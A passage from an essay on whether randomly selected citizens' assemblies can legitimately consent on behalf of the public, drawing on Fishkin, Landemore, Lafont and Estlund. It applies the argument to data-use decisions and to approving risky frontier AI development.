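All these studies measure perceived legitimacy, which matters in practice because, as Abiri notes, people are more likely to comply with a power they believe is rightful. But people can be mistaken about whether a process is legitimate. In the experiment with the AI interviewer, the researchers arranged the results in advance by choosing which people to display so that the majority always opposed the participant. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages "were not real", but then decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording among them. The recordings were genuine.

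Public approval or disapproval of an assembly is poor evidence of whether it has a right to make binding decisions. The mild preference for advisory assemblies in Finland does not show that a binding one would be wrong. Cristina Lafont's objection to deferring to an assembly would still apply even if a survey found that most people were happy to defer. If 80 per cent of Americans approved of a global assembly's decision to slow AI down, their president would have a strong political reason to adopt it, but the assembly would have no more authority over a laboratory in California or Shenzhen than before.

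## Whether a sample can consent for everyone else

Public approval does not give an assembly the right to bind people, so defenders of assemblies need another argument. James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, says a good sample shows what the whole public would think if it could study the question. Hélène Landemore says an assembly's members are democratic representatives because everyone had an equal chance of being selected. The philosopher Cristina Lafont replies that everyone else would still have to obey strangers whose judgment they had no part in forming.

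### What the public would think

Fishkin reasons that a random sample begins with roughly the same mix of opinions as the public, so the public's opinions would have changed in the same way if everyone had gone through the same discussion. He therefore takes the members' final answers to show the public's "considered judgement". Revel and Pénigaud call this argument counterfactual because it describes what the public would want after such a discussion, not what it wants now.

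It is reasonable to infer what the public would think from a sample if the sample is good and the briefing is fair. In a real national debate, though, millions of people would get information from campaigns, friends and the news, and might reach other conclusions. The inference is therefore only about what the public would think under conditions the organisers chose.

Predicting that people would agree is also different from getting their agreement. Fishkin seems to accept this. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) quotes his remark that several hundred people speaking for a nation is different from the nation speaking for itself. A review essay, *The Theoretical Debate about the Sortition Turn*, presents him as wanting lotteries to complement existing institutions, whereas Landemore wants a new kind of democracy. His argument supports giving an assembly's advice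 a serious hearing, but not giving the assembly the right to decide.

### An equal chance of being chosen

Landemore distinguishes representation, democratic representation and legitimacy in *Open Democracy* (2020). People represent others if they stand in for them and the relevant audience accepts this. They are democratic representatives if the position was open to everyone on equal terms. They are legitimate if they have a moral right to give binding orders. She thinks lotteries with frequent rotation are more democratic than elections, because voters favour candidates who are charismatic, wealthy or well connected.

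Her main precedent is Athens, where at most about 8,000 of some 30,000 male citizens attended the People's Assembly, yet Athenians treated its decisions as those of the whole people. When the assembly chose to invade Sicily in 415 BC, all the citizens took responsibility for the disaster, including those who had stayed at home. But a citizen who stayed at home could usually have attended and spoken against the invasion, an opportunity that someone who is never selected by lottery doesn't have.

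An equal chance also requires conditions that few assemblies meet. Landemore says compulsory service, as in jury duty, may be the only satisfactory way to get a true cross-section, and most invited people now decline. Rotation works best in small places. Belgium's German-speaking region has about 76,000 inhabitants and a permanent citizens' council, and she cites an estimate that a resident has a 67 per cent chance of being selected at some point in life. If a global assembly replaced 1,000 members every year, a person's chance over 60 years would be about one in 137,000. To match the Belgian figure, it would have to replace about 150 million members a year.

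Landemore says a panel can have good democratic credentials and still lack legitimacy, which she ties mainly to authorisation by a majority of the people it represents. Citing her to show that a fair lottery alone gives a panel binding power leaves out this part of her argument.

She argues that elections do not produce consent either. At best a majority voted for the winners, and she asks by what "alchemy" the consent of some becomes the authorisation of all. An earlier agreement on the rules would not help, because no country's citizens ever agreed on them unanimously. If legitimacy required everyone's consent, no government would be legitimate. This is a good reply to critics who reject an assembly only because people outside it never agreed to it, but it also means the assembly's defenders cannot claim the public's consent.

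### Lafont's dilemma

Lafont argues that because governments enforce political decisions, the people who make those decisions must do more than find the best policy. They also owe reasons to everyone who must obey, including those whose opinions they consider wrong.

Supporters praise assemblies because discussion improves the members' judgment and because the members resemble the public. Lafont argues that these two merits undermine each other once an assembly has binding power. If better judgment justifies the power, the members don't need to resemble the public, and a panel of experts or one that included well-informed foreigners might do better. If resemblance justifies it, discussion is a problem because it changes the members' minds but not the public's. She cites the political theorist John Parkinson, who points out that informed members become more like experts than like ordinary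 citizens.

Suppose 60 per cent of the public opposes a policy. If the assembly opposes it too, its decision adds little authority, because parliament could have learned as much from a poll. If the assembly supports it, the majority has to accept a policy it still opposes, on the grounds that it would have supported the policy if it had taken part.

When a citizens' assembly agrees with the public, the agreement shows that a popular opinion survived a serious attempt to argue against it, which a poll cannot show. The assembly's authority is harder to defend when it disagrees with the public, because nobody can vote its members out. Elected parliaments also pass unpopular laws, but opponents can campaign to replace the members and repeal the laws.

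In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) defines "blind deference" as deferring to someone without any reason to expect decisions one would endorse on reflection, given one's own interests and values. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about pensions and trusts a party that shares her values does not. In Lafont's view, choosing freely to defer makes no difference, and citizens who handed every decision to a dictator would not be governing themselves, even if they could take the power back later.

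Lafont argues that citizens have no more reason to expect to agree with the majority of a panel than with the minority. Outsiders might trust an assembly because its members are people like them, but she replies that the members also differ from one another. Someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce, and a good sample includes people who would side with each.

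That conclusion goes too far. If 70 of 100 representative members support a proposal after discussion, an outsider who doesn't know how her values compare with other people's has about a 70 per cent chance of agreeing with the majority. Lafont herself accepts that deferring to a majority of voters isn't blind, because majority rule gives people what they want most often. The same reason applies to a representative panel. *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (Goodin 2020) defends this kind of middle ground, in which people reasonably take other people's judgments into account in making their own.

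But the 70 per cent is an average, so it doesn't reassure people who know their values are unusual. A member of a small religion that forbids the editing of human embryos can predict that a panel will probably rule against her. The problem is that the panel can do so without having to persuade her. Lafont's objection is therefore weak when an undecided voter follows a panel's advice, but much stronger when a panel binds people who already disagree. A ruling on the pace of AI would bind many such people.

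### Who answers for the decision

Parkinson raised another objection in his 2006 book *Deliberating in the Real World*. People outside the room did not choose the members and cannot remove them, so the members are not accountable to them. A politician who votes for a disastrous law may lose her seat, but a panel member has no office to lose, and often nobody outside knows her name.

Landemore ranks accountability below equality and inclusion. She sees it as a remedy for the distance between rulers and ruled, and an aristocracy could be accountable too. Rotation limits how long anyone can misuse power, but it doesn't make anyone answer for a decision already taken, and the next panel can correct only reversible mistakes.

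Landemore (2017) explains in *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy* that the political theorist Nadia Urbinati sees representation as a continuing exchange between citizens and the people they elect. Landemore objects that citizens in this exchange may criticise as much as they like but never decide. In 2024 Lafont and Urbinati published *The Lottocratic Mentality*, a book arguing against replacing elections with lotteries. Petit and Oleart cite it among works expressing doubt that mini-publics make politics more democratic, especially mini-publics with little connection to parliaments or to wider public debate.

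In a country of many millions, a voter has a tiny influence on who governs, and under a national lottery she would have a tiny chance of governing. Landemore thinks the lottery is not obviously worse. But elections have one advantage, which is that people can combine their votes. A million people who want slower AI development can vote together, form a party and bargain with other parties, but they cannot pool their chances in a lottery.

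### Juries, delegated trust and advice

Defenders of binding assemblies often point to juries, in which a dozen people chosen by lot can send someone to prison. The comparison supports giving a panel a narrow task under an existing law, but not letting it set a whole society's tolerance for risk. Juries get their power from a law and apply rules made by others to a single case. They usually have to agree unanimously or nearly so, and a convicted defendant can appeal. Lafont adds that courts exclude jurors who are likely to be biased, so juries are not designed to mirror the public.

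Another reply is that people cannot study every issue and have to trust somebody. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a response to Lafont, stresses that the division of labour in modern societies leaves citizens knowing little about politics. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that people with no view on a referendum could follow an assembly's recommendation. Lafont worries that this would make it harder for the losing side to reopen the question. If 65 per cent would have supported a measure anyway and voters who trust the assembly raise the total to 80, the result exaggerates how convinced the public is.

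André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg propose a more careful rule for voters, which Lafont finds plausible. Voters can follow an assembly that confirms what they already think. If they are undecided, if the assembly contradicts them, or if its members were almost evenly split, they should treat its recommendation as a reason to think again and look at its arguments.

Public scrutiny would also make people's deference to an assembly less blind. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) proposes pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public could examine each bill before it became law. This would help, although the elected chamber would provide most of the accountability.

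Lafont wants assemblies to inform the public, which then decides. A minority that has lost the argument for years can say only that the majority is wrong. If a representative panel studies the question and agrees with the minority, the minority has independent evidence to show the public. A referendum can follow, though Lafont acknowledges that voters may never hear what the panel learned.

She also thinks that bypassing the public causes problems later. The philosopher Philip Pettit has proposed a commission of experts and citizens to oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians cannot exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that persuading citizens is the only lasting protection, and that manipulation could not bring the death penalty back to Europe because most Europeans have settled against it. However, France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when polls still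 showed majority support for it, and public opinion changed later. A decision that most of the public opposes at first can therefore last. But an elected parliament made the French decision, and voters could have replaced its members.

### Actual, hypothetical and normative consent

Actual consent has to come from the person affected, so a panel's members can consent only for themselves, and recommending a policy for others does not count as consenting to it.

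Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to if asked. Doctors rely on it when a patient is unconscious, and try to work out from her beliefs and wishes what she would have chosen. Social contract theorists use a more abstract version. John Rawls, for example, asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Landemore calls hypothetical consent "no consent at all". A panel can provide evidence of how many people would agree to something after hearing the arguments, but much weaker evidence of whether any particular person would. If 70 per cent of patients accept an operation, that is a poor reason to perform it on an unconscious woman who left a letter refusing it, and no reason to perform it on someone who is awake and says no.

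The political philosopher David Estlund proposes a third kind, called normative consent. *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* starts from duties that people have without agreeing to them, such as helping someone in need. Estlund thinks a duty to obey can arise similarly. If it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority when asked, the refusal has no effect, and the person must obey as if she had agreed. His example is a flight attendant who directs passengers to help the injured after a crash. A passenger who refuses because he dislikes taking orders still has to help.

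Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, explains that Estlund is trying to solve the "problem of massive nonconsent", which is that most people never agreed to obey their government. Edmundson doubts that Estlund's solution, normative consent, works. Even if it does, some wrongful refusals still count. Suppose a woman refuses, purely to annoy her neighbour, to let him into her garden to fetch his dog. Her refusal is wrong, but if the dog is safe, he should stay out. A refusal that protects someone's own body counts even more clearly. Normative consent is most plausible when a person has to follow an instruction and least plausible when others want to do something to her, such as expose her to a risk of death.

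| Kind of consent | What must be true of the person | What a panel's vote can show |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | She agreed and could have refused | What the members accept for themselves |
| Hypothetical | She would agree if asked under good conditions | Roughly how many people would agree after the same process |
| Normative | She would be wrong to refuse | Whether informed people find the reasons convincing, but not whether refusing is wrong |

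### Seventy votes out of a hundred

Suppose a panel of 100 people considers whether to allow faster AI development. Experts say it would bring several important treatments ten years sooner and would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that kills most people on Earth. After several weekends of deliberation, 70 members accept the risk and 30 do not.

If the members were a true random sample who judged independently, an observer could infer that between 61 and 79 per cent of the public would accept the same risk after the same process. This doesn't show that a majority accepts the risk now, and it applies only to the risk the experts described. If the real risk is five percentage points, the 70 members have not accepted it, just as a patient who agrees to a safe operation has not agreed to a dangerous one.

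The average can also hide a difference in support between people who stand to gain and everyone else. Suppose 20 of the members are seriously ill and 18 of them vote yes, along with 52 of the other 80. Support is then 90 per cent among the ill and 65 per cent among everyone else. A healthy person who isn't on the panel should expect to agree with it less often than the 70 per cent average suggests, and someone waiting for one of the treatments should expect to agree more often.

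None of this cancels the objection of the 30. Each person has a claim against others who would put her life at risk, and normally only she can waive it. The 70 can waive their own claims but not those of the 30. They also can't waive the claims of people outside the assembly who would have voted the same way, because nobody has asked those people, so at most 70 of the world's 8.2 billion people have agreed to the risk.

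A lack of consent cannot be enough to rule out a risk, or it would rule out driving, flying and building dams, which all endanger people who never agreed to them. But traffic laws come from governments with authority over the people on the roads, most of whom also benefit from driving or deliveries. If too many people die, voters can demand lower speed limits. No government has that authority over everyone whom an AI catastrophe would kill, and no later vote could undo the damage.

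The 30 would face a similar difficulty if they had won, because patients who died waiting for a treatment would not have consented to the delay. Many philosophers think exposing people to harm needs a stronger justification than failing to help them, which would give the 30 the better complaint. Others reject the distinction, or think that enough saved lives would outweigh it. Either way, a count of 70 to 30 doesn't provide the good reasons a decision needs or give anyone the authority to make it.

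Estlund's theory does not show that a sample can consent for everyone else. It applies only if it would be wrong for the 30 to refuse, but they heard the same experts as the others and were not convinced, which is some evidence that a reasonable person can refuse. Children and people not yet born would also bear the risk, and organisers cannot include the unborn in a sample.

### Consent assemblies for data

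Under the "collective consent" that Kyi and colleagues propose, a regulator or a company would first submit a written request explaining what it wants to do with people's data, why, and what the likely effects are. A neutral body, such as the national data protection authority, would run the assembly. Members would rule on a purpose, such as improving websites, rather than on each company separately. A new group would reconsider the decision when the technology or the law changed.

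The proposal is a design exercise that uses two invented cases instead of a trial. In one, members let websites study visitors' clicks to improve their pages but not to run advertising experiments. In the other, they refuse to let platforms sell users' old photographs to a start-up that trains image generators, because the users could not have foreseen this when they agreed to the platforms' terms.

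Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only decisions with at least 75 per cent support, so the 70 votes in the example above would not be enough. The rules would need a default for split assemblies, and the natural default for a question of consent is no. They would also have to limit repeat requests, because a company can return with a revised proposal after a refusal. If 65 per cent of the public would accept a use of data, a random panel of 40 has about a 12 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. A company that asked five separate panels would have nearly an even chance of getting at least one yes.

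Three features make the idea plausible for data. The people affected are often a definable group, such as a platform's users. The terms can change, since a company can stop collecting data and delete much of what it has. Kyi and colleagues also want individuals to be able to opt out, because they accept that a collective decision reduces personal autonomy. They suggest separate assemblies for groups with special needs, such as children.

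The right to opt out is the feature that brings the scheme closest to consent. EU data protection law requires consent to be specific and given by a clear affirmative act. Kyi and colleagues concede that a collective decision may not be specific enough, and suggest that assemblies could instead recommend default settings that each person can accept or change. This version is the easiest to defend because everyone can still refuse, but a person who never hears about the default has not agreed to it.

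The right to opt out is also weakest in some of the cases that motivate the proposal, such as street cameras. If a company cannot find people to ask for their consent, it will usually struggle to tell them they can opt out, or to remove their data if they do.

### The same conditions for advanced AI

Some decisions about AI resemble decisions about data closely enough for a similar scheme to work, while others do not.

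| Condition | Website data | A chatbot's behaviour | Building frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people affected form a definable group | Mostly | Users do, but other people may be affected too | No, the group is everyone, including future generations |
| Someone can reverse the decision | Usually | Yes, by rewriting the rules for later versions | Only before a model escapes control, its weights become public or it causes a catastrophe |
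| Individuals can opt out | Often | Users can change settings or products | No |
| An authority can enforce the terms | A data protection authority | A regulator, where the law covers it | Only within its own jurisdiction |

An assembly could reasonably choose a chatbot's default tone. It has a weaker claim to decide whether the chatbot may write personalised political messages. Those call for a law to protect people who don't use the chatbot and so can't opt out by closing an account.

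Who runs the assembly also matters. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's point that a company's authority does not come from the consent of the people it governs. A developer that convened a consent assembly would be asking a group it had assembled for permission that only the people at risk, or a public authority acting for them, could give.

A government could make decisions about frontier AI more reversible by asking for permission in stages. Panel members might approve training one model for six months, on condition that the developer keeps the weights secret and stops if the model fails a safety test. A new panel would then decide whether to continue. This would limit how much any one panel could commit other people to, if the tests worked and the developer could still shut the model down. But a person who objected would still be exposed to whatever risk the panel accepted, because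 declining to use the model would not protect her from a catastrophe.
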